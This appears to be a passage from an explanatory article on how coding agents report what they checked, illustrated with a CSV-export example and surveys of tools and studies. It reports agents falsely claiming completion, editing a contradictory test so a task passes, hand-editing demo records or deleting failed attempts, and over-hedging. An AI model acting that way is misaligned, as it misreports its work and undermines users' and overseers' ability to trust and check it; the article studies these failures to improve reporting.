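Even a check run on the current code covers only the inputs and conditions it used. If an agent exports 20 invented orders from a local copy of the wholesaler's application, it has not tested real orders, other accounts or longer lists. The user can weigh these gaps only if the agent reports them.

### Four things to disclose

The gaps differ in what the user can do about them:

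| What the agent discloses | Example from the CSV export | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A check failed | An older test of the invoice page fails at commit a41c | Ask for a repair or accept the fault |
| A check could not run | The agent has no login for the live site | Provide access or run the check |
| Nobody tried a path | Nobody has requested the file from an account that isn't allowed to see the orders | Ask for the check or accept the risk |
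| The agent assumed something | It took "the orders on screen" to mean the 50 on the current page | Confirm or correct the assumption |

"Could not run" and "did not try" are easy to confuse. An agent that reports "I could not test the live site" when it never tried to log in has made a false claim about its own actions, and the user may waste time looking for an access problem.

An agent can often check its assumptions about data or settings itself, for example by searching the database for customer names with commas or reading the server's configuration. But no test can show what the user intended, such as whether they wanted 50 orders or all of them, so the agent has to ask or tell the user which interpretation it chose.

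### Why "not checked" needs its own status

If a report allows only "pass" and "fail", an unfinished check must be recorded as one or the other. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes a common result in which the test step times out, no test has failed, and the setup shows green. Recording a failure for a test that never ran is also misleading, because the user may search for a fault in code that nobody tested.

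Zafar develops Loom, an open-source tool that gives coding agents memory and information about a codebase. When Loom reviews a change, it reports "covered, no gaps" only if every check behind that verdict ran in full. Otherwise the verdict is "unsettled", with a list of the checks that did not finish or were inconclusive. Known problems take priority, so Loom still reports a failed check when another check is unfinished.

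Loom applies the same rule to searches. If it finds no caller for a function, it returns "not established", because the program may call the function in a way the search cannot detect. An agent that took the empty result as proof that the function is unused might delete code the program needs. Zafar is describing his own tool, so his post explains the reasoning but is not independent evidence that the design works.

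### When something blocks the check

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report such obstacles. It used 102 solvable repair tasks from Python projects and introduced faults into the agents' working environment, such as a read-only source folder or unreadable test files. An agent could end a run by submitting its work with a flag indicating whether it had verified the result and, if it hadn't, a reason.

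One of their measures, report grounding, is whether the final report names the blocking condition and cites evidence that the agent observed in the same run, such as an error message. The table shows the results for six faults that only outside help could clear. In a second set of runs, agents also had a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions for using it. The figures in the third column are the original rates plus the published changes.

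| Model | Grounded reports | Grounded reports with the handoff tool | Runs that hit the limit without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 70.9% | 80.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54.9% | 77.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.9% | 97.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.3% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.9% | 82.3% | 87.1% |
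| Haiku 4.5 | 4.2% | 70.7% | 90.4% |

A run without a final report counts as ungrounded. Haiku and Kimi usually kept working until they ran out of their 80 steps, so their low rates mostly reflect missing reports. With the handoff tool, they stopped and wrote a report far more often. GPT-5.6 Sol always ended its runs voluntarily and still improved with the tool, perhaps because the tool's form has fields for the obstacle and the evidence.

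Other faults let the agent edit the code but blocked its tests. The agent was then supposed to save its work and mark it as unverified. Without the handoff tool, it did so in 78.8% of runs where the environment stopped responding after an edit, but in only 12.1% of runs with unreadable test files. The agent wasn't necessarily dishonest in the remaining runs, since an agent can write its own test when it can't read the existing ones.

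Chen and colleagues could rarely tell whether a "verified" flag was justified. Agents in their experiment set the flag 5,674 times. The audit supported 37 of these flags, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false flags could be anywhere from 0.30% to 99.35%. Reporting only the 0.30% figure would have meant counting every unresolved flag as correct, with almost no evidence for doing so.

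A yes-or-no flag can also hide useful detail. In nine runs with a missing software library, GPT-5.6 Terra marked its work as verified after testing the code in isolation or with a substitute for the library. Eight of the nine reports disclosed that the library was missing, but a user who read only the flag would not have known this.

An agent should make a reasonable attempt to run a check before reporting that the check could not run. In one set of runs, the environment rejected two calls and then recovered. In ten of the 816 runs with the handoff tool, the agent asked for help and changed no code, although it could have continued. A report of a blocked check is therefore more useful if it includes what the agent tried.

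Agents described the obstacle more reliably than their own progress. A language model rated 3,149 of the handoff requests, classifying 99.7% as fully describing the obstacle but 35.7% as giving only a partial account of what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had verified. From a partial account, the person taking over might learn that the source folder was read-only but not whether any edits existed or had passed a test.

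These ratings have limits. The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models under test, and nobody measured its agreement with human readers. The grounding measure relies on matching words, so a report can score well and still contain a false statement.

### Why a missing test does not make a claim unfaithful

An agent that has only edited the code can truthfully report that it added an Export button, but it needs more evidence to report that staff can export their orders.

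Some claims are safe to infer from a tool's normal behaviour. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran npm install, a command that installs JavaScript packages, and reported that it had created package-lock.json. The command succeeded and the file had not existed before, but the agent did not check that it was there. The annotators accepted the claim because npm normally creates this file, but the researchers' automatic detector rejected it. If every statement needed its own check, agents would have to run many pointless checks or add a caveat to almost every sentence.

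Disclosure also matters because an agent's actions can look deceptive until someone reads its report. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks in which two tests required different results for the same input, so no correct program could pass both. In nine of 36 runs, the agent edited the contradictory test and submitted the task as done. A label based only on the record of its actions marked all nine as false claims of completion, but the agent had disclosed the edit in all nine reports.

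None of the 36 runs hid the problem, which shows that checking actions alone can overcount deception. But the pilot used one small model on toy tasks, with only 12 runs for each version of the prompt, so it can't show how often larger agents disclose such edits.

A report may disclose an edit but omit the assumption behind it. The agent described one such change as fixing "a typo in the regression test". The user learned that the test had changed, but the agent presented its guess about which of two conflicting tests was wrong as a fact. A clearer report would be: "Two tests require different results for the same input. I assumed that the older one is correct and changed the other."

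### What a claim should name

Guidance for coding agents asks them to report which commands they ran and what the results were. In the cases Yang and colleagues studied, agents had often run the commands they reported, but claimed a broader outcome than those commands established. The researchers propose that a claim of completion or working behaviour state which artifact or version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified.

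The suggested correction for the plugin that hung at startup includes the test conditions and what was left untested. To follow the proposal in full, the agent would also identify the build it tested and point to the test's output.

Yang and colleagues also turn their four categories of unfaithful claims into questions for someone deciding whether to accept the work. The last column applies them to the CSV export:

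| Possible problem | Acceptance question | For the CSV export |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Which required outcome and conditions has the agent established? | Did it export a filtered list longer than one page? |
| Misreported observation | What does the record actually show? | How many orders does the downloaded file contain? |
| Misattributed evidence | Does the evidence belong to the named source, artifact and version? | Is the site that the agent tested running commit a41c? |
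| Faulty explanation | What supports the stated cause or rule? | Did anyone show that the missing quotation marks shifted the columns? |

The same information helps when another agent continues the work in a new session. Yang and colleagues recommend that progress records keep established results, with their evidence, separate from pending checks. Otherwise, the next agent may build on an unverified claim as if someone had confirmed it. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether these design proposals improve readers' decisions.

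### One export, three reports

Suppose the agent has finished the export feature at commit a41c. It clicked the export button in a local copy of the site with 20 invented orders and received a file containing those 20 orders. Its six new unit tests pass. An older test of the invoice page fails, as it did before the change. The agent has no login for the live site.

An overstated report would be:

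> "Done. The Export button works and staff can now download all their orders as a CSV file. All tests pass."

The record contradicts the last sentence, and the claim about all orders goes beyond a run with 20. A faithful report could be:

> "At commit a41c, the Export button downloads the orders on the current page. I tried it in Chrome on a local copy with 20 invented orders, and the file contained the same 20. The six new unit tests pass. One older test for the invoice page fails, as it did before my change. I have no login for the live site, so I have not tried the export there. I also have not tested whether an account without permission to see the orders can download them. I took 'the orders on screen' to mean the current page, which shows up to 50 orders. Should the file include every order that matches the filter?"

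An over-hedged report would be:

> "I made changes intended to add an export feature. It may work in some situations, but I cannot guarantee that it is correct, secure or compatible with your system. Please test everything thoroughly before use."

Nothing in the over-hedged report is false, but it leaves out the successful run and the six passing tests. The user would have to repeat checks the agent had already made, and still wouldn't know about the failing test or the 50-order limit.

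Yang and colleagues suggest evaluating agents with such a comparison. All three reports describe the same work, so they should receive the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. An evaluation that penalised only false claims would reward the over-hedged report, and training on its scores could teach agents to leave out real results.

### Choosing which gaps to report

A long list of caveats can hide an important gap. If the agent warns about old browsers, power failures, future library updates and unusual fonts, the user may miss the warning that account permissions were not tested. Many such caveats apply equally to any program, so they give the user no information about this one.

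To choose which untested paths to mention, the agent can suppose that a path fails and consider whether the user would still merge, release or build on the work. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that the depth of checking depend on the decision the report supports. In one of their cases, an agent gave a wrong count in a comparison of directories, but the comparison was still usable. A developer who believed the false claim that a fix was "already on that PR", however, could have relied on merged code that didn't contain the fix.

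How much a gap in testing matters depends on how the code will be used. If the wholesaler is about to release the export to all staff, the untested permissions should be near the top of the report. They matter much less for a demonstration on a laptop with invented orders. If the agent doesn't know how the user will use the code, it can say which decision the gap affects: "Test the download from a restricted account before you release this."

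Smaller gaps often don't need their own sentence. If an agent reports that it tested a change "in Chrome, with 20 invented orders", readers can infer that it hasn't tried Firefox or a list of 5,000 orders. Stating test conditions precisely shortens a report because many gaps no longer have to be listed.

### Asking about paths the agent has not mentioned

An agent may also leave out a gap it could have identified. In a self-published test described in Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it in the same session. They named the critical failures that depend on how the software is deployed 13% of the time in open-ended reviews, and every time when a question pointed to the relevant situation.

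One task was to export a database table to a CSV file. The code loaded the entire table into memory before writing the first row, which is harmless for a small table but can crash the program on a large one. In an open review, a model wrongly praised the code for processing rows one at a time. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the models calculated that the code would need about 500 gigabytes of memory and recommended reading the rows in smaller portions.

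Another task involved a program that runs scheduled jobs. If a company runs two copies of it, both carry out every job, so a customer might pay twice. Four of the five models never raised this in open reviews, and the fifth did so 8% of the time. The models more reliably found faults visible in the code itself, such as wrong logic or missing error handling.

The comparison probably overstates how much the models could have reported but didn't. The question "What happens with 500 million rows?" reveals most of the answer, and nothing in the request for an export function suggested such a large table. The test also covered reviews, not the reports agents write after finishing a task. @KatanaLarp, the pseudonymous author, chose the ten scenarios and was still collecting data when the article appeared in March 2026. Newer versions have since replaced two of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6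 and GPT-5.4.

Asking the agent specific questions is a quick way to look for untested paths. The wholesaler's user could ask what happens if a filter matches 500,000 orders or two employees export at once. The agent's answer would be a prediction, so each path should stay marked "not checked" until someone runs it.

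## Which report formats tie each claim to its evidence?

In the faithful report on the CSV export, the agent wrote that its six new unit tests pass. A user who doubts this has to find the test run in the transcript. Some report formats make that easier by linking a claim to a log or attaching a recording, while others restrict what the agent may claim before it has run a check. The formats also differ in who produces the evidence.

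### Citations to files and terminal output

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers codex-1, the model behind the first cloud version of Codex. OpenAI trained the model to cite its work with links to the files it changed and the terminal commands it ran.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the system message, whose standing instructions require the model to place each citation directly after the words it supports. A file citation consists of a path and line numbers, and a terminal citation consists of an identifier for a piece of output and the line numbers within it. When the model reports on a pull request, file citations belong in the summary of changes and terminal citations in the testing section.

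With invented file names and identifiers, a report on the export could look like this:

> **Summary**
> - Added a function that converts orders to CSV text (export.py, lines 12–38)
> - Added an Export button to the orders page (orders.html, lines 54–57)
>
> **Testing**
> - The six new unit tests pass (terminal output 7c2e, lines 1–9)
> - One older test of the invoice page fails, as it did before the change (terminal output 91ab, lines 3–20)

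A reader who follows a terminal citation sees the output itself instead of the model's account of it, but the model still chooses which command to run and which lines to cite. In the last item, the cited lines could show that the invoice test fails now, but the agent would also have to cite a run on the earlier version to support "as it did before the change".

File citations are weaker evidence because they only show that the cited lines exist. In the tooltip case described earlier, the agent could have correctly cited the line that imported the tooltip even though the button had no tooltip.

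The citations also don't reach colleagues who review only the pull request, because the system message tells the model to put them in its final response but not in the pull request's description.

If a project's AGENTS.md file (instructions for agents, stored with the code) lists checks, Codex must run all of them after its last code change, which guards against citing outdated results. At launch, Codex had no internet access, so none of its citations could have come from a live site, but OpenAI made access available a few weeks later. OpenAI also told users that they still had to review and validate all generated code themselves.

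### Training against false completion claims

In early tests, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed to have completed tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that did not exist. The Codex system card treats this as a risk separate from ordinary coding mistakes.

To train the model, the company altered real working environments and generated artificial ones. Some lacked important files, while in others the task assumed a different repository from the one the agent had received. The company penalised results inconsistent with the model's actions and rewarded the model for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment and uncertainty.

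On a synthetic test set of such situations, the agent correctly stated that it could not complete the task in 85% of cases, up from 15%. The test situations resemble those used in training, though. The card also gives no figure for tasks the agent could have completed, so it doesn't show whether the agent gave up more often on those.

The comparison is between the model before and after this training, not between reports with and without citations, so it provides no evidence that citing logs makes reports more accurate.

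### Pass, warning and fail marks

The system message that OpenAI published in May 2025 doesn't ask for a mark beside each command. Such marks appear in *Codex system prompt* (2025), an unofficial copy of a later prompt, dated September 2025, whose authenticity is unconfirmed. It tells the agent to put a symbol before every test or check command:

| Symbol | Meaning in the prompt |
|---|---|
| ✅ | The check passed |
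| ⚠️ | A limitation of the environment affected the check |
| ❌ | The check failed because of an agent error |

In the prompt's sample answer, a type checker gets a warning because some of its dependencies are missing. The warning distinguishes a check that could not run properly from one that failed.

The scheme has no suitable mark for the older invoice test, which failed, but not because of an agent error. It also has no place for checks that nobody tried, such as the untested account permissions, because the agent attaches each mark to a command. A type check and a full run in a browser would get the same green tick, although they support very different claims.

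BGR's *ChatGPT's Codex Feature Just Got A Big Upgrade* reported in September 2025 that every Codex task returned logs, test outputs and citations. According to a copy of a prompt posted by Tech Dev Notes, the command-line version should keep its final message very concise and include steps for verifying anything it could not do.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* contains newer guidance for developers who build their own applications on the company's models. Its sample prompts instruct the model to check its work against the whole request before calling it complete, to state its assumptions, and to write a final answer that makes sense to someone who has not read the earlier messages. None of the prompts call for citations, but they are suggestions for other applications and don't describe how Codex reports its work.

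### Rules about what must come before a claim

Another approach leaves the layout open but requires the agent to run a check before it claims anything. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases a Major Update to Codex* lists Superpowers among the plugins that Codex supports. Superpowers includes a skill, which is a set of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work, called "verification before completion". The skill prohibits completion claims without fresh evidence.

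Before making a claim, the agent has to identify the command that would prove it and run that command in full. It then reads the output, checks the exit code, counts the failures and compares the result with the claim. If they don't match, it must report the actual state. The skill also lists what each kind of claim requires:

| Claim | Evidence required | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Test output with no failures | An earlier run |
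| The build succeeds | Exit code 0 from the build command | A clean linter run |
| The bug is fixed | A test of the original symptom | A change to the code |
| A regression test works | The test fails without the fix and passes with it | A single pass |
| A subagent has finished its work | A diff that contains the changes | The subagent's report of success |
| The work meets the requirements | A line-by-line checklist | Passing tests |

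These rules would have prevented several of the unfaithful claims described earlier. An agent that tested the original symptom would have restarted the server whose database tables were missing, or started OpenCode with the rebuilt plugin. The row on regression tests applies the idea behind mutation testing, since removing the fix deliberately breaks the code.

"Fresh" means that the agent ran the command in the same message as the claim. This rule is easy to follow but can cause unnecessary reruns. Assay's claim records, by contrast, stay valid until the code they depend on changes.

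The skill's examples are less strict than its table. In one, the agent runs 47 tests, all of which pass, and concludes that the bug is fixed, but the example doesn't show that any of these tests reproduces the original symptom. In another, the agent ticks off requirements such as user login by naming the lines of code that implement them. It correctly identifies a missing logout feature, but its ticks show only that code for the other features has been written.

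Anthropic gives similar advice for CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for its coding agent. The sample instructions tell the agent to run the build, the tests and the linter before it reports any task complete, and to paste their output. They also state what a healthy result looks like, such as a build that ends with "Build succeeded". Applied to the export, with invented totals, the evidence could be:

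> make build: Build succeeded
> make test: 212 passed, 1 failed (invoice page)
> make lint: 0 warnings

The failed test is easy to see here, but the sample also requires every test to pass and tells the agent to fix the code when one fails. An agent that followed this literally would have to repair the invoice page before reporting the export as complete, even though the user never asked for that repair.

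According to Anthropic, the evidence comes from the toolchain because the agent pastes the literal output. But the paste still passes through the model. An agent that had filtered Biome's output down to one reassuring line, as in the earlier case, could have pasted that line accurately. Readers can check the paste against the session transcript or the results that CI attaches to the pull request.

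An organisation can also enforce the rule with hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points in a session. A hook can require the checks before a turn ends, as described earlier, and it can also block edits to test files during a bug fix. Passing a test that existed before the fix, and that the agent could not rewrite, does not prove that the bug is gone, although Anthropic calls it proof. The security patches described earlier often passed a fixed crash test that the agent had not written, but still broke the behaviour the developers intended.

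Under Vercel's *Verification Gates*, a 2026 lesson on building a coding agent, the agent should report exactly which checks it ran, which were blocked and which were unavailable. The checks don't all have to pass, or even run. Instead of "I fixed the bug", for example, the agent should name the line it repaired, report that the type check passes and add that its approval settings blocked the tests. Under this rule, the agent could finish the export while the invoice test still fails, as long as it reported the failure.

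According to the lesson, a report's wording can also hint at whether the agent ran a check. An agent that did tends to give a specific result in the past tense, while phrases such as "should be fine" suggest that it didn't. This may help a reader decide what to question first, but precise reports can be wrong too. For example, the agent that reported 14 to-do files had listed only 10.

### Labels on each claim

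Agentic Coding Guide's *Verification* recommends that agents end a task with two lists. "Verified" covers what the agent actually ran, checked or observed. "Assumed" covers anything it could not validate directly, such as behaviour that depends on the environment. For the export, the lists could be:

> **Verified**
> - At commit a41c, the six new unit tests pass.
> - In Chrome, on a local copy with 20 invented orders, the downloaded file contained the same 20 orders.
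> - One older test of the invoice page fails.
>
> **Assumed**
> - "The orders on screen" means the orders on the current page.
> - The export works on the live site.
> - Accounts without permission to see the orders cannot download them.

The format is short and separates observations from guesses. However, the three assumptions require different responses from the user, who can clarify what they meant, provide a login for the live site, or ask the agent to test the permissions. Calling the permissions an "assumption" can also mislead, because the agent may never have thought about them before writing the list, so "not tested" would be more accurate.

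Users might also miss the failing invoice test. It is in the first list because the agent verified the failure, but a user looking for problems might read only the second. Separate lists for failed and untried checks would solve this but would make the report longer.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes a claim-evidence matrix for the peer review of computational research. Each row contains a claim, the evidence from running the code, a caveat and a status.

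The paper's invented example is a program that schedules traffic in a communication network. One claim is that the scheduler reduces delays under bursty traffic. This claim is "scoped", meaning that it holds within stated limits, because the experiment runs successfully five times but uses only synthetic data. A second claim, about packet loss, is "partial" because one comparison program fails at the highest loss rate and the experiment ran only three times. The claim that the scheduler works in real 5G networks is "unsupported" because the submission includes no test on such a network.

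The same columns work for the CSV export:

| Claim | Evidence from a run | Caveat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export downloads the orders on the current page | Browser run at commit a41c | 20 invented orders on a local copy | Scoped |
| Names with special characters export correctly | Unit test with a comma in a name | No test with a quotation mark or a line break | Partial |
| Export downloads every order that matches the filter | None | The code exports only the current page | Unsupported |
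| Accounts without permission cannot download the orders | None | Nobody has tried | Unsupported |

The last two rows show that the three statuses don't distinguish claims known to be false from claims that are unresolved. Nobody knows whether the claim about permissions is true, but the agent can tell from its own code that the claim about filtered orders is false whenever the matching orders fill more than one page. An agent's report would need a fourth status for contradicted claims.

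In the proposal, authors submit a list of claims, each with the script and the measurement that should support it. The conference or journal then runs the scripts and generates the matrix. Authors can correct their code or list of claims, which triggers a new run, but they can't edit the generated text.

A coding agent could likewise name the evidence in advance. If it had written before starting that a filtered list of 60 orders should produce a file with 60 rows, the user could have settled the question about "the orders on screen" at once. Chen presents the proposal as a vision for future systems, so the example shows how the matrix would work but not whether it helps reviewers make better decisions.

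### Screenshots, recordings and repeatable demonstrations

For changes to a user interface, an image can be easier to judge than a log. Google (2025) considers scrolling through raw tool calls tedious, so agents on Antigravity, its development platform for coding agents, produce "artifacts" for the user to inspect, such as task lists, screenshots and browser recordings. The user can comment on an artifact, and the agent incorporates the comment without stopping its work.

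In Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent writes a plan and a task list before coding, presents diffs as it generates code, and then produces a walkthrough that explains what it did and verifies the results. In another Google tutorial, the walkthrough lists the completed features, the technology used, the validation results and instructions.

A walkthrough can combine a list of completed features, which the model writes, with a recording of what happened in the browser. AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which the agent adds a small card to a page of random artworks and returns a recording from Chrome. A blue circle marks the mouse in the recording, so the developer can follow each click.

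For the export, the recording would show the agent opening the orders page, clicking Export and opening the file. The user could quickly see whether the button works and looks right, but would still have to compare the rows themselves. The recording normally wouldn't show which commit was running. A screenshot would prove only that the button appears. In either case, the agent chooses what to capture, so the user doesn't see paths it didn't try.

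The unofficial *Codex system prompt* also calls for a screenshot when the agent makes a visible change to a web application that it can run. If the browser tool fails, the agent should report that it tried but could not take a screenshot, so that the missing image doesn't look like an oversight.

Willison (2026) wants to see a feature running before he trusts it. His tool Showboat, described in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, helps an agent build a document that shows what its code can do. When the agent passes Showboat a command, the tool runs it and adds both the command and its output to the document. The agent can add notes and images between the commands.

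Part of a Showboat document about the export could contain:

```
wc -l orders.csv
21 orders.csv

head -n 2 orders.csv
order,customer,date,total
1001,Miller Hardware,2026-03-02,84.50
```

The first command counts the lines in the downloaded file, which has a header and 20 orders. The second prints the header and the first order. Neither shows that the file came from the Export button, so the document should also include the browser step that downloaded it. Willison built Rodney for such steps. It lets an agent open pages, click elements and take screenshots from the command line. *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* describes his later tool, which records a browser session as a video.

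Showboat also has a command that reruns the whole document and checks whether any output has changed, so the reader doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent did. Willison says he is not entirely convinced by the design of this feature. The output can also change for harmless reasons. On the live site, for example, the number of orders would change as soon as a customer placed a new one.

A more serious problem is that the document is a plain text file, so agents can edit it directly instead of running their commands through Showboat. Willison has seen them do this, which means the output in the document might not match what happened. Another command deletes the most recent section, which is useful after a typing mistake, but an agent could also use it to remove a failed attempt so that the reader sees only the run that succeeded.

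### Signed records

A digital signature lets a reader detect edits like these. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that connects a commit with the agent sessions that produced it. They propose this because a commit records what changed, but not which model and tools changed it or whether a person reviewed the work.

Software outside the agent's control records each session, including the prompts, the tool calls with their results and the agent's replies. When someone commits the code, this software hashes every session log, writes a statement about the commit and signs it. The agent must not have access to the signing key or the stored logs, because an agent that could rewrite the logs could invent the evidence.

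The statement follows in-toto, an existing format for signed claims about how people and tools produced a piece of software. It has a subject, which identifies the result of the work, and a predicate, which contains the claims about how that result came about. A shortened version for the export would contain:

| Part of the statement | Content for the export |
|---|---|
| Subject | Commit a41c, with its location and hash |
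| Predicate: kind of process | Code development |
| Predicate: provider | Names and versions of the harness and the model |
| Predicate: session logs | Location and hash of each log |
| Predicate: requirement | The request for an Export button |
| Predicate: owner and reviewers | The responsible user and anyone who reviewed the work |
| Predicate: result | Completed |

Before the code is merged or deployed, a gate retrieves the statement for that commit. It checks the signature, confirms that the subject matches the commit and recomputes the hash of each log. If the statement is missing or a hash differs, the gate blocks the change. Kainan and Hershman point out that GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if it was skipped. A missing statement must therefore produce a failed check, or the change could go through without any evidence.

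The signed statement doesn't tie individual claims in a work report to their evidence. "Completed" means only that the commit is ready for review before a merge. A reader still has to find the six unit tests, the browser run with 20 orders and the failing invoice test in the session logs. The signature adds assurance that nobody has changed the logs since the software signed the statement.

Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement, not that the statement is correct or includes every relevant fact. For example, if a developer also used another agent whose session never reached the recording software, the signed statement would omit that session.

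The link to a commit can also break. Developers often reorganise their commits before merging, which gives the same changes a new identifier. The authors therefore recommend issuing the evidence for the commit that reaches the project's main branch.

The proposal includes another signed record for judgements about the sessions. An evaluator, which can be a language model, reads the logs and decides whether the agents followed a written policy. The record contains the policy, the result, and the evaluator's name and version. If a company's policy required every completion claim to have a matching check in the log, the format would come closer to linking claims with evidence. The paper describes these components but doesn't report on their use.

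### Which formats grade the evidence?

Some of these formats classify a claim or a check, while others attach evidence and leave the judgement to the reader:

| Format | Who produces the evidence | What a reader does to check it | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | The agent's commands produce the output, and the model selects lines | Opens the cited lines | None |
| Marks for each command | The model assigns the mark | Compares the mark with the output | Pass, warning or fail |
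| Superpowers' rule | The agent runs a command for each claim | Decides whether the command fits the claim | Sufficient or not sufficient |
| Pasted output | Commands produce it, and the model copies it | Compares it with the transcript or CI | None |
| "Verified" and "assumed" lists | The model sorts its own statements | Looks for a check behind each "verified" item | Two labels |
| Claim-evidence matrix | In the original proposal, the conference or journal runs the code | Opens the script and output for each row | Scoped, partial or unsupported |
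| Walkthrough | The model writes text, and the browser supplies images | Watches the recording or repeats the steps | None |
| Showboat document | The tool captures output, and the model writes notes | Runs the document again | None |
| Signed record | Software outside the agent records the sessions | Verifies the signature and hashes, then reads the logs | None for individual claims |

None of these formats grades evidence by the five levels. Superpowers' rule comes closest because it requires a different kind of check for each kind of claim. Vercel's rule distinguishes a check that the settings blocked from one that the project doesn't have, which would be a useful addition to the marks.

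A report can also combine these formats. A row in a claim-evidence matrix could contain a terminal citation, so the reader sees both the agent's grade and the output behind it. If the agent graded a claim "scoped" after a run with 20 orders, the reader could open the output and count the orders.

### Do any of these formats make reports more accurate?

None of the documents that introduce these formats compares the same agent with and without the format. Superpowers' skill cites 24 earlier failures as its motivation, and Willison bases his view of Showboat on his own frequent use. Vercel presents its rule as the difference between trusting an agent's output and rerunning every check, but gives no measurements. Anthropic suggests tracking how often agents' changes pass CI on the first attempt and how long reviews take. Both measures could improve because the agent writes better code, even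 if its reports remain just as inaccurate.

The handoff experiment in *Knowing When to Stop*, described earlier, comes closer to such a test because its form had fields for the obstacle and the evidence. All eight models wrote more grounded reports with the form, but they also received a new way to stop working and instructions for using it, so the experiment doesn't show that the form alone caused the improvement. Researchers could isolate the effect of a format by giving agents the same finished work and transcript, asking for reports in different formats, and counting the unfaithful claims and undisclosed gaps in each.

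## Which reports and evidence do developers actually read?

In interviews, developers say that they rely on plans, test results and short summaries, often skim the code, and mostly skip the logs. Experiments show that even people who examine the evidence can miss the fault.

### What developers say they read

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used coding agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered what developers did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers identified four shortcuts that participants used when reviewing finished work.

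Developers often draft a plan with the agent before it writes any code, and several later treated that plan as a record of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one participant said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but a plan written before the work can't show which steps the agent skipped or failed.

Some developers also read test results instead of code. One participant always tells the agent to run the tests and show the results, because a bad result is easier to spot than a fault in the code. Another would stop reading code altogether if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. Few projects could guarantee that, judging by the security patches and hidden tests described earlier.

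A third shortcut is skimming. Before pushing code, one developer looks at every method signature (the line that gives a function's name and inputs) and asks the agent about any that seem unnecessary. The same developer glances at the agent's closing summary to see whether the changes match the stated reasons. Another asks the agent to diagram how data moves through a large pull request, and uses the diagram to check that the main parts are connected.

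Developers tend to trust the agent when they don't know the subject. One participant usually has to accept what the model writes for an unfamiliar library. Another released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A third gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident if the answers agree, although both agents could make the same mistake.

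Some participants read much more. One approves "every single line" of code that belongs to a larger system, because colleagues depend on that participant to know how it works. Another goes through the diff file by file, starting with the most important features. Some developers review the whole change again after a correction, because an agent that fixes one problem may also change something else. But one participant is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

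Hardly any participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study read logs during a run. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and those who opened the logs only skimmed them. The researchers suspect this is because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who leave an agent working for hours may need the logs more.

These accounts can't show how common each habit is. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and people may describe their reviews as more or less careful than they are. But Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard similar remarks when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One user doesn't look through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another won't use an AI's output directly if the task is important, but accepts it more readily when little is at stake.

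### What a reader of the summary alone receives

A developer who reads only the agent's final message sees a small part of what happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They used two measures to compare each session's final message with the log of the agent's actions.

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that the report doesn't refer to. A language model split each report into separate claims, and the researchers' software matched each claim with at most one action in the log:

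omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. Omission is high largely because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Even if each claim matched a different action, omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A good summary also does little to lower omission, because "I updated three files" can match only one of the three edits.

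*Recoverability* measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. The researchers gave a language model only the report and had it list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. No human readers took part. The researchers then compared the number of actions of each type with the log and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that match the log) with recall (the share of logged actions that the list includes).

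The average F1 score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. Brevity lowers this score too, so an entirely accurate report can score below the median. For example, if a model correctly infers four actions from a session with 59, its precision is 4/4 and its recall is 4/59, which gives an F1 score of 8/63, or 0.13.

A report can leave out routine actions without misleading anyone. While adding the CSV export, an agent might open 30 files, search for the word "orders" several times and retype a misspelled command. The wholesaler doesn't need these details to decide whether to release the export. The failing invoice test matters far more, but leaving it out of a report on 59 logged actions would raise omission by less than two percentage points.

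Omission is also a weak indicator of the work's quality. After the researchers accounted for factors such as session length, omission was only about 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where a developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written.

Of the claims in the reports, 32.0% concerned an outcome, such as "All tests pass", and only 5.3% stated that the agent had not done something, or roughly one such statement for every five reports. Some of these were reassurances, such as not having modified a configuration file, so statements about checks the agent did not run must be even rarer.

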